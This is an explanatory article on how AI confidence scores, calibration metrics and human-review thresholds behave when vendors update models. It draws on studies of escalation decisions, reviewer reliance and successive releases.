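# Keeping AI confidence scores reliable for human review when the model is updated

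## Confidence scores, calibration and the decision to ask a human

A confidence score estimates how likely an AI system's answer is to be right. Organisations use these scores to let the system act on high-scoring answers and have a person decide the rest. This works only while a given score keeps its meaning. Vendors regularly replace the models they sell, and answers that the new model scores at 0.9 may be right more or less often than answers the old model scored at 0.9.

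Take an insurer that has a language model read incoming claims and propose to pay or refuse each one. Every proposal comes with a score between 0 and 1, and the insurer picks a threshold, say 0.95. The system carries out any proposal that scores 0.95 or more. Anything lower goes into a review queue, where an employee reads the claim and decides. Handing a case over in this way is escalation; much of the technical literature uses the word deferral. Two quantities describe how such a queue performs at a threshold τ, here in the form that *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives them:

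$$\text{Coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\text{cases scoring at least } \tau}{\text{all cases}} \qquad \text{Risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{wrong answers scoring at least } \tau}{\text{cases scoring at least } \tau}$$

Coverage is the share of the work that the system does alone, and risk is the error rate within that share. Raising the threshold can only lower coverage, and it lowers risk only if the wrong answers tend to have low scores. The best threshold depends on what a mistake costs compared with a review.

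### Where the score comes from

A language model produces text, so a deployer needs a method for getting a confidence score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sorts the available methods by the access to the model and the number of runs each one needs.

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to write a number such as "85%" next to its answer. This number is called the model's stated confidence. The method works with any model that returns text, and it takes one call. In a variant, a second model reads the answer and rates its hedging ("probably", "might"). An update to either model can then change the score.

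Other methods aim at internal confidence, which comes from the model's computations or its behaviour over several attempts and not from what it writes about itself. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step they compute a probability for every possible next token. A deployer can combine the probabilities of the n tokens in an answer, usually as a geometric mean, so that a long answer does not score low merely for being long:

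$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{everything before it})\right)$$

This method also takes a single call, but the provider has to share the probabilities. Repeated sampling works without them. The deployer asks the same question, say, ten times and uses the share of replies that agree with the chosen answer as the confidence score, which takes ten calls per case. A deployer who has the model's weights can also estimate confidence from its activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. This isn't possible with most commercial models, because customers can only use them over the internet and don't have the weights.

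Even token probabilities are often unavailable. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, the interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude ignores requests for token probabilities and returns exactly one answer per call. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, has listed token probabilities as unsupported for the reasoning models among them, which work through a problem before they answer. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned the probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. The reply was that this is intended and that no 3.X model returns them. Anyone who had based a threshold on these probabilities could not refit it after the upgrade.

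### Measuring whether a score is any good

Calibration is agreement between the score and the observed frequency. Among all the answers that score 0.80, 80% should be right, and likewise at every other value:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n answers into M bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, takes the distance between accuracy and mean score in each bin, and averages those distances with each bin weighted by its size:

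$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{mean score}_m\right|$$

Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If someone picks one right answer and one wrong answer at random, AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A score that does no better than chance gets 0.5, and one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one gets 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that gives every right answer 0.02 and every wrong one 0.01 still gets 1.0.

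The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, responds to both properties. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

and lower is better. Brier remarked that forecasters could not "game" his score, as the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts, and a line of algebra shows why. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has probability p of being right, and reports s. The expected penalty is

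$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2 = p(1-p) + (s-p)^2$$

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when s = p. Honest reporting therefore gives the best expected score, and a rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Winkler and Murphy defined it this way in 1968, according to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026). Even replacing the squared distance between s and y with the plain distance would lose this property, because a forecaster who believed 0.8 would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 0.8 but only 0.20 for reporting 1. The guarantee also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score.

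The Brier score splits into two parts. Group the answers by the score they received, so that n_k answers have the score s_k and a fraction o_k of them are right. Then, as *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) sets out,

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k (s_k - o_k)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k\, o_k(1-o_k)$$

The left-hand sum measures miscalibration. The right-hand sum, the refinement term, reflects discrimination because it shrinks as answers with the same score become nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

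### Two invented models

Two models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 80 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence score of 0.80. Model B gives 0.99 to each of its 80 right answers and 0.89 to each of its 20 wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (ten bins) | 0 | 0.186 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.159 |
| Miscalibration part | 0 | 0.159 |
| Refinement part | 0.160 | 0 |
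| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Model A's Brier score is an instance of a general result that *PredictaBoard* (2025) states: a forecaster who always reports the overall success rate q scores q(1 − q), here 0.8 × 0.2. For Model B, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.89, and the Brier score is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.89². (With five bins instead of ten, 0.89 and 0.99 would share a bin and Model B's ECE would be 0.17.)

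Model A has a perfect ECE and Model B a poor one, though their Brier scores are almost equal. But Model A's scores are useless for deciding which answers a person should review. A threshold of 0.80 or less lets all 100 answers through, 20 of them wrong, and any higher threshold sends all 100 to a person. With Model B, a threshold of 0.95 lets the 80 right answers through and sends only the 20 wrong ones to review. Model B's scores are badly off as probabilities, but anyone with a record of past cases can correct them by learning that 0.89 from this model means "wrong". No such correction can help Model A, because it gives right and wrong answers the same score.

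The example is extreme, but the same problem occurs in real evaluations. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined a method for adjusting image classifiers' scores that earlier researchers had recommended for its low calibration error. On a standard set of photographs in 100 classes, the method cut the calibration part of the Brier score to less than a tenth, but it also cut accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%. Tao and colleagues evaluated 80 language models and found that good calibration did not reliably come with good ranking either. To route cases to human reviewers, a deployer needs to check discrimination first and then choose a threshold that fits the model in use.

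### Why a threshold belongs to one version

Suppose the vendor replaces Model B with a successor that separates right answers from wrong ones equally well, but gives right answers a score of 0.99 and wrong ones 0.97. At the old threshold of 0.95, every answer passes without review, including 20 errors. A manager could easily mistake the empty review queue for an improvement. Raising the threshold to 0.98 fixes the problem completely, because only the 20 errors then go to review. If the successor had been Model A, all 100 cases would have gone to review, and no new threshold would have helped.

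A threshold can become unreliable even when the model stays the same. *UniGuard* (2026) reports a test of a guardrail, a model that screens the requests or actions of other AI systems for safety. The researchers used development data to set a threshold at which the guardrail would decide 80% of cases alone. On three unseen benchmarks, the share it decided alone fell to 34%, 42% and 41%, so reviewers would have received about three times as many cases as planned. Training the model with an added calibration objective kept this share substantially higher. The test changed the cases rather than the model, so it does not measure the effect of a model update, but it shows how large the error can be when a threshold is reused under new conditions.

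For the purpose of setting a threshold, a model update is any change to the deployed model, whether to its weights, its post-training (the tuning that follows the main training run), or its default settings or instructions. OpenAI tells customers to expect behaviour to change between snapshots, its dated copies of a model, and advises them to pin one version and run their own tests. Pinning only delays an update, because OpenAI retires old snapshots. Its *Deprecations* page lists the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 and the April 2025 snapshot of o3 for shutdown on December 11, 2026, and recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for both. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, barring safety or legal reasons, so that customers can test the replacement. Preview models may get two weeks' notice.

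Changes in settings are easier to overlook. Anthropic has made Claude 5 models reason before answering by default, so a customer who changes only the model's name may also change how the model arrives at its answers. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who used token probabilities as a confidence signal for classification labels reported getting them normally at first, but getting an empty list after turning on a fixed output format.

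### The measurement protocol

An insurer that wants to compare two versions before switching needs to measure both in the same way, because small differences in method matter a good deal. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. Each model answered each question once, under a prompt that asked for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. The researchers then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the verdict on correctness fixed, and varied only the text before the answer when they read off its token probabilities. In one reading that text was the question alone, and in another it was the full prompt that had produced the answer.

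For the same answers from the same models, the average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt. The ranking of the answers also changed. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757 on average, and it rose in all 20 combinations. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which is between those two values, so a team could conclude that it is better or worse than token probabilities depending on whether they measured those probabilities after the bare question or the full prompt.

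Average ECE was almost the same after the bare question (0.309) and the full prompt (0.308), but the mean token score went from below the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations to above it in all 20. ECE misses this change because it uses absolute differences between confidence and accuracy. Someone who checked only ECE would therefore not expect a fixed threshold to send far fewer cases to review after the full prompt.

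Most of the shift came from an ordinary instruction. When Kim and Kang replaced the plain question with a request for only a short guess, AUROC rose from 0.549 to 0.722, even though the new prompt didn't mention confidence. A company could make a similar edit to its prompts without anyone considering the effect on the review queue.

They also tested whether a correction fitted under one prompt works under the other. They used a standard recalibration method, which fits a function that turns raw scores into observed frequencies. When they fitted and applied the correction under the same prompt, the Brier score was 0.196 after the bare question and 0.170 after the full prompt. Swapping the corrections raised these scores by 0.124 and 0.149, to about 0.32 in both cases. A constant forecast of the overall success rate can never score worse than 0.25, so on average using the other prompt's correction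 was worse than having no confidence score at all.

The spelling of a correct answer can affect a model's stated confidence. When the researchers supplied a correct trivia answer in the dataset's preferred spelling instead of another accepted spelling, the models stated 0.114 more confidence. They stated only 0.056 more confidence in a correct reference answer than in a plausible wrong answer from another model. This matters when one model checks another's work, and Kim and Kang warn that a confidence threshold set on a model's own answers does not carry over to answers from other sources.

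The effect appeared at least as strongly in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters, but it mostly shrank when the models chose among lettered options. The study did not test closed commercial models, long answers or reasoning before the answer. It also varied the prompt but not the model version, so it is only indirectly relevant to upgrades. It shows that a careless comparison can produce a difference as large as the one the deployer is looking for.

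Keeping the protocol fixed means using the same questions, prompt, answer format and rule for marking answers right, and reading the score at the same point. In practice, an upgrade often brings a new prompt. Anthropic, for example, suggests that customers moving from OpenAI rework heavily tuned prompts. Comparing the old model under the old prompt with the new model under the new prompt then mixes the effects of two changes. Running the old model under the new prompt as well would separate them, but this has to happen before the vendor shuts the old model down. The threshold should come from the model and prompt that will be in service together.

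## An experiment on when models hand decisions to people

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) expressed the trade-off between the cost of a mistake and the cost of a review as a formula for the threshold. They then let eight language models decide when to hand a case to a person, and compared the models' choices with the formula. The insurer's staff applied a numerical threshold to the model's score. In this experiment each model made the decision itself, so the researchers had to infer its threshold from its choices.

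### What acting and asking cost

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. A review costs $c_\ell$ in labour, and acting on a wrong answer costs $c_w$, which is larger. Acting on a right answer costs nothing, and the reviewer always decides correctly. The expected cost of acting is then $(1-p)c_w$, while escalating always costs $c_\ell$. Escalating is cheaper when

$$c_\ell < (1-p)\,c_w \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w} = \tau^*$$

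The best threshold τ* depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 50% if an error costs twice as much as a review, 75% if four times as much, and 95% if twenty times as much. The insurer's threshold of 0.95 therefore makes sense if a wrongly decided claim costs about as much as twenty reviews. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer.

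The formula requires the true probability p, but a model has only an estimate. Suppose the estimate is always too high by μ. The model then acts when p + μ ≥ τ*, so the bias lowers the effective threshold to τ* − μ. If errors cost four times as much as reviews, τ* is 75%, and a model that is 10 points overconfident also acts on cases whose true chance of being right is between 65% and 75%. At 70%, acting costs 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 reviews on average, against 1.0 for escalating. A model that is 10 points underconfident also wastes money, because it escalates a case at 80%, where acting would cost 0.8 reviews on average.

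DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias, whether positive or negative. The loss on a single case is $c_w$ times the distance between p and τ*, so cases close to the threshold add little loss and a large bias adds disproportionately more. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the best policy would cost the equivalent of 75 reviews per 100 cases. A bias of 10 points in either direction would raise this to 79, and a bias of 20 points to 91, close to the 100 for reviewing everything.

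A deployer who knows the bias can adjust the threshold to cancel it. If the score is always 10 points too high, a threshold of 85% selects the same cases as a threshold of 75% would with a correct score. But the adjusted threshold fits only that version of the model.

### Eight models and four kinds of decision

The researchers tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: Qwen, OpenAI's GPT-5, Meta's Llama and Mistral. The models had to predict real decisions by people: whether a hotel guest kept or canceled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan application, whether crowd-workers labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. GPT-5-mini was not tested on the films because of content filters. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the human record, even if, for example, the lender had made a bad decision.

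Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read the case, explained its reasoning in one sentence and predicted one of two outcomes. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. Most trials also included an accuracy signal, a sentence based on a decision tree (a simple statistical model that sorts cases by their features). One example was that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

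The signal lets the researchers separate how confident a model is from how confident it needs to be before it acts. They know what accuracy figure the model was given, so they can measure how often it escalates at each level. Without the signal, the model has to rely on its own estimate. The researchers ran 250 scenarios per condition, or 50 when the model reasoned at length before answering.

### Where the models drew the line

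All eight models escalated less when accuracy was higher, but the accuracy at which they stopped escalating most cases varied widely. For each model, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to the escalation rates and defined the implicit threshold as the accuracy at which the line crosses 50%. Solving the cost formula for the cost ratio, $c_w/c_\ell = 1/(1-\tau)$, gives the relative cost of an error at which each threshold would be the best one.

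| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost, in reviews, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% escalation even at perfect accuracy, which no cost ratio justifies. The other thresholds are not mistakes in themselves, since the prompt in these trials did not specify costs, but they show how much a change of model can alter a workflow. If a company moved from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini without changing its prompt, its system would go from treating an error as about eleven times as bad as a review to treating it as about twice as bad.

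The larger model in a family did not consistently have the higher threshold. The larger Qwen model's threshold was 25 points higher than the smaller one's, while GPT-5-mini's was 38 points lower than the smaller GPT-5-nano's. With two models per family, the experiment cannot rule out a weaker pattern across a larger set. The thresholds are also rough summaries, because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose, which a straight-line fit does not show.

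### What the models' choices imply about their own accuracy

To estimate how accurate each model thinks it is, the researchers measured its escalation rate again without the signal. If a model escalates 30% of cases both without the signal and when the signal puts accuracy at 85%, they would infer that the model estimates its own accuracy at 85%. This method assumes that removing the signal changes only the model's estimate. If a model also becomes more cautious because the prompt contains less evidence, the method will underestimate the model's confidence.

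By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. Their average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while their actual average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. Mixtral 8x7B was the most overconfident model on average but also one of the two least likely to act on its own, so a deployer could not have predicted from a model's confidence how often it would escalate.

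GPT-5-mini looks well calibrated on average, since it estimated its accuracy at 80% and was right 78% of the time. But its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on some loan applications to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. The proof about bias assumes a constant error, which a deployer can cancel by moving the threshold. Here, correcting for the average error would move the threshold by 2 points and leave both of these errors almost unchanged. A deployer would need to measure the bias for each type of case, and measure it again after an update.

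### Telling or teaching the model the cost rule

The researchers tested whether a prompt could bring Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini closer to the best policy. They told the models that a wrong answer carries four times the penalty of escalating, let them reason at greater length, or did both. They then counted how often each model made the choice with the lower expected penalty, which is to answer when the chance of being right is above 75% and escalate when it is below.

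| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Signal and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Signal and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Signal, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved substantially only when it was both given the costs and allowed to reason. GPT-5-mini improved with either one, possibly because its lowest setting still allows a little reasoning. Even in the best condition, GPT-5-mini chose the more expensive option about one time in eight, although the prompt contained everything needed to work out the answer.

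Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, removed nearly all of these errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out a short calculation. The model subtracts the accuracy given in the signal from 100% to get the error rate, multiplies that by the cost ratio and escalates if the result is above 1. For the loan applicants with 91% approval, an error cost of four reviews gives 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, so the model should act. An error cost of twenty gives 1.8, so it should escalate. The trained model chose correctly in every test for eleven of twelve combinations of dataset and wording, and in 98.3% of tests for the other. It also scored 100% on the film ratings, which it had not been trained on.

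When the researchers took the signal away, the share of correct choices fell to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but training had taught it only the cost rule and not how accurate it was, so it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. The averages overstate how well it chose, because they cover six cost ratios from 2 to 50. When an error is fifty times as costly as a review, the threshold is 98%, so a model that assumes 80% accuracy for everything will escalate and nearly always be right to. At a ratio of 4, where the right choice depends on the case, the model chose correctly between 48% and 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

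That limits what fine-tuning offers a deployer, because a model trained on the cost rule is of little use without a reliable accuracy figure for each type of case, and a deployer who has those figures can apply the rule in a line of ordinary code. Two other studies also support keeping the rule outside the model. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models still answered almost every question. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini averaged −0.54 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Applying the cost rule to its stated confidence afterwards raised this to −0.09. Declining every question would have scored 0, so the rule recovered most of the lost points, but the model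 still lost some through overconfidence.

Moon tested open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that the prompt's wording affected how often they abstained far more than the threshold stated in it. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was right. Moon also fitted a threshold outside the model on one set of trivia questions. On another set, at a threshold of 0.75, this did worse than simply offering the model the option to abstain.

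### When the reviewer can be wrong

These calculations assume that a review always produces the right decision. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops that assumption for a weaker AI agent that hands work to a stronger one. If the stronger agent is right with probability q, escalating costs $c_\ell + (1-q)c_w$, and the threshold falls to $q - c_\ell/c_w$. With errors four times as costly as reviews and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the threshold drops from 75% to 65%. For the case at 70%, acting still costs 1.2, but escalating now costs 1.4, so the overconfident model would have been right to act.

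For a person who sees the AI's answer, the chance of deciding correctly also depends on whether that answer is right. Let a be the share of right AI answers that reviewers keep, and r the share of wrong ones that they replace with the right answer. A review then catches (1 − p)r errors and spoils p(1 − a) right answers. It is worth its cost if the difference is larger than $c_\ell/c_w$, which gives

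$$p < \frac{r - c_\ell/c_w}{1 + r - a}$$

If reviewers never make mistakes, a and r are both 1 and this is the original threshold.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured both rates. They gave 100 students hard visual puzzles, and four groups also saw an AI's answers, 60% of which were right. The share of AI errors that students corrected ranged from 16.2% with written explanations to 37.5% with the AI's probabilities for each option. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = .055), so the study does not establish that seeing probabilities helps people catch errors. Students who saw the probabilities kept 75.8% of the AI's right answers. If reviewers matched that group's rates and an error cost four times as much as a review, a review would be worthwhile only when the AI's chance of being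 right was below about 20%. An experienced claims handler should do much better, since students working without AI solved only 24.6% of these puzzles. But the best threshold depends strongly on how well the reviewers perform, which few deployers measure.

The same team gave 80 students logic questions from the law school admission test. This time written explanations worked best. Students who saw them corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors and got 72.5% of the questions right. Students who saw probabilities got 47.0% right, which was less than the 60% they would have scored by accepting every AI answer and about the same as the 48.5% for students who saw only the AI's answer. ChatGPT-5 wrote these probabilities when asked for them, and it often gave very high ones to wrong answers. The probabilities in the puzzle study came from a network trained on that kind of puzzle.

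Cohen and colleagues also used the puzzle probabilities to route cases instead of just displaying them. They accepted the AI's answer when its top option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise kept the student's answer. This would have given 69.5% accuracy, compared with 60.5% when the same students decided every case themselves. The researchers calculated this from existing responses and did not run a separate test, but they had fixed the 10-point rule before they looked at how the students did.

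Showing reviewers a confidence score can also make them more likely to accept an AI's high-confidence errors. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 people judged whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 32 of 40 cases. People got 78.0% right without the AI, 79.0% when they saw its suggestions, and 82.5% when they also saw its confidence, which is about one more case in 40 than the AI got right alone. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so comparisons with that group are not fully randomised. The AI made four of its eight errors with high confidence and four with low confidence. Compared with seeing only the suggestion, also seeing the confidence cut the odds of accepting a low-confidence wrong suggestion by 39% but nearly tripled the odds of accepting a high-confidence one.

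Another group saw how often the AI had been right about similar people. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article from the same team, recommends this kind of information to designers of medical systems and calls it especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results only weakly support that claim. Both this group and the group that saw confidence scores were more likely to accept confident errors than people who saw only the suggestion, and the two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

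Reviewers' reliance on high scores is a reason to check discrimination, meaning how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, before showing them any. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve logic puzzles, then revise their answers after seeing advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 points when right advice had a high label and wrong advice a low one, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. The researchers describe this as the effect of calibration, but they varied discrimination. In a skin-cancer screening task, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) found that showing calibrated uncertainty was not enough on its own, but that it helped people adjust their reliance when it was presented as frequencies. People may also largely ignore the score. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and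 AI answering questions together, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers.

People can learn to correct a misleading score if it still separates right from wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right, with its confidence score as their only useful clue. When the AI was overconfident, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, as high as with an unbiased score. When high scores meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. Participants found out after every trial whether they had judged correctly, while a claims handler may wait months to learn that a payment was a mistake. Each participant also saw only one pattern, so the experiment does not show how quickly people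 would unlearn the old model's pattern after an update.

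## How the meaning of a confidence score differs between models and versions

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cases through a model that acts without human review on any case it scores at 0.9 or higher. The vendor then releases a new version, and the company runs the same cases through it with the same threshold.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions scoring 0.9 or more | 700 | 850 |
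| Share of those that are right | 95% | 90% |
| Decisions sent to review | 300 | 150 |
| Share of those that are right | 55% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| Errors that nobody reviews | 35 | 85 |

The upgrade more than doubles the number of errors that nobody reviews, from 35 to 85, even though the new version is more accurate and halves the review load. The old version made 170 errors, and the threshold sent 135 of them (79%) to a person. The new version makes 145, but the threshold sends only 60 of them (41%).

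If reviewers correct every error they see and an error costs as much as k reviews, the total cost is 300 + 35k reviews with the old version and 150 + 85k with the new one. The upgrade loses money once an error costs more than three reviews. A threshold of 0.9 makes sense for a company whose errors cost about ten reviews each. The upgrade raises that company's total cost from 650 reviews to 1,000, as much as having people check every decision.

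A higher threshold would help only if the 85 errors score lower than most of the right answers above 0.9. The totals in the table do not show whether they do, so the company needs the individual scores and outcomes.

### Which cases change

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple check for each update. Let g(x) be what the system does with case x, such as answer, abstain or escalate. The drift between versions t and t+1 is the share of cases on which they do different things:

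$$D_{t,t+1} = P\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

In the example, D is at least 0.15, because the review queue shrank by 150 cases. It could be as high as 0.45 if the two queues had no cases in common. The company can't judge from D alone whether the update was good or bad, but can use it to identify which cases to inspect. D also leaves out cases where both versions act without human review but give different answers, so the company needs to check correctness separately.

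Changes of that kind occur even when a new version is better overall. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for questions that an old model got right and its successor got wrong. They studied six updates to open models, mostly of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one example, a teacher gives 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated a weekly income of $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, which counts the classes for only one weekday. On one set of programming problems, the old models solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

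The old model's confidence only partly explained which answers would break, and it explained less on harder tasks. A company therefore can't assume that the cases its old version handled with high confidence are safe under the new one. The new model's own confidence was the best warning on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities the two versions gave to the same text helped more often. No signal was best for every update. Sheng and Lu also showed that a system could send risky cases back to the old model, but this works only while the old model is available. Many of their signals also require access to a model's internal values.

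### Successive releases on the same questions

To see how an upgrade affects a threshold, a deployer would want calibration and discrimination figures for successive releases of one product, measured on the same questions with the same prompt. There is little direct evidence of this kind, and most of it dates from 2025.

The clearest comparison is in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which tested four of OpenAI's reasoning models with the same prompt, asking for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems that the models almost always solve. The paper measures calibration error with a variant of ECE that squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more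 weight.

| | Hard: accuracy | Hard: mean confidence | Hard: calibration error | Easy: accuracy | Easy: mean confidence | Easy: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 96.4% | 100% | 4 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 96.2% | 100% | 4 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 96.9% | 99% | 3 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 96.7% | 84% | 24 |

From o1 to o3, the calibration error fell by more than half on the hard questions but rose sixfold on the easy ones. A review threshold of 0.9 would have sent almost none of o1's answers to the easy questions to a human. o3 got nearly all of the easy questions right, but its mean confidence on them was 84%, so at least 7% of its answers must have scored below 0.9, and probably many more did. A company with mostly easy cases would have seen its review queue grow for no benefit. Between the smaller models o3-mini and o4-mini, the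 error also fell on the hard questions but hardly changed on the easy ones.

The improvement on hard questions is also less useful than it looks. When Han and colleagues replaced o3's confidence scores with random numbers, the calibration error was 36, not significantly different from the 34 with its real scores. On a test that models mostly fail, lower confidence reduces the error even if the scores are unrelated to which answers are right. The prompt also affected the error. When the researchers asked the models to explain their confidence, o3's error on the easy problems fell from 24 to 9, even though o3 gave no explanation.

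Later results suggest that calibration can get worse again. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard of August 2025 includes an entry with 25.32% accuracy and a calibration error of 50. A University of Sydney (2026) article gives GPT-5's accuracy on the test as 25.3%, so the entry is probably GPT-5, although only the accuracy links the two. If so, the calibration error of OpenAI's models fell from 83 with o1 to 34 with o3, then rose to 50 with GPT-5. The comparison with o1 is flawed because contributors' questions qualified only if several leading models of the time answered them incorrectly. This lowers the accuracy of models from that period and can make later models look better calibrated.

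Accuracy on *Humanity's Last Exam* is a poor guide to calibration. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test, updated in September 2026, two models with accuracy of about 46.5% have calibration errors of 20 and 51. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, its public dashboard also measures overconfidence on these questions, which should make it easier to track products over time.

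Tao and colleagues tested 80 models with the same prompt on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. They were not studying updates, but their models include several successive releases that can also be compared. For stated confidence, six pairs of successive releases compare as follows.

| Update | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku to 3.5 Haiku | 42.1% → 60.3% | 0.498 → 0.297 | 0.525 → 0.676 |
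| Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash | 65.0% → 78.5% | 0.273 → 0.177 | 0.687 → 0.721 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | 72.6% → 79.1% | 0.208 → 0.176 | 0.706 → 0.748 |
| Grok 2 to Grok 3 | 72.6% → 77.4% | 0.215 → 0.081 | 0.670 → 0.790 |
| o1-mini to o3-mini | 71.3% → 79.7% | 0.218 → 0.161 | 0.776 → 0.757 |
| Qwen2.5-32B to Qwen3-32B | 66.3% → 69.7% | 0.251 → 0.228 | 0.709 → 0.689 |

Calibration improved in all six updates, but in two of them the scores became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A newer model can also have a lower expected calibration error (ECE) without being more cautious. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. If GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were both overconfident in every bin, mean confidence rose from about 93% to 97%, and ECE fell because accuracy rose by more. At a fixed confidence threshold, GPT-4.1 would then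 probably have acted without human review more often than GPT-4o.

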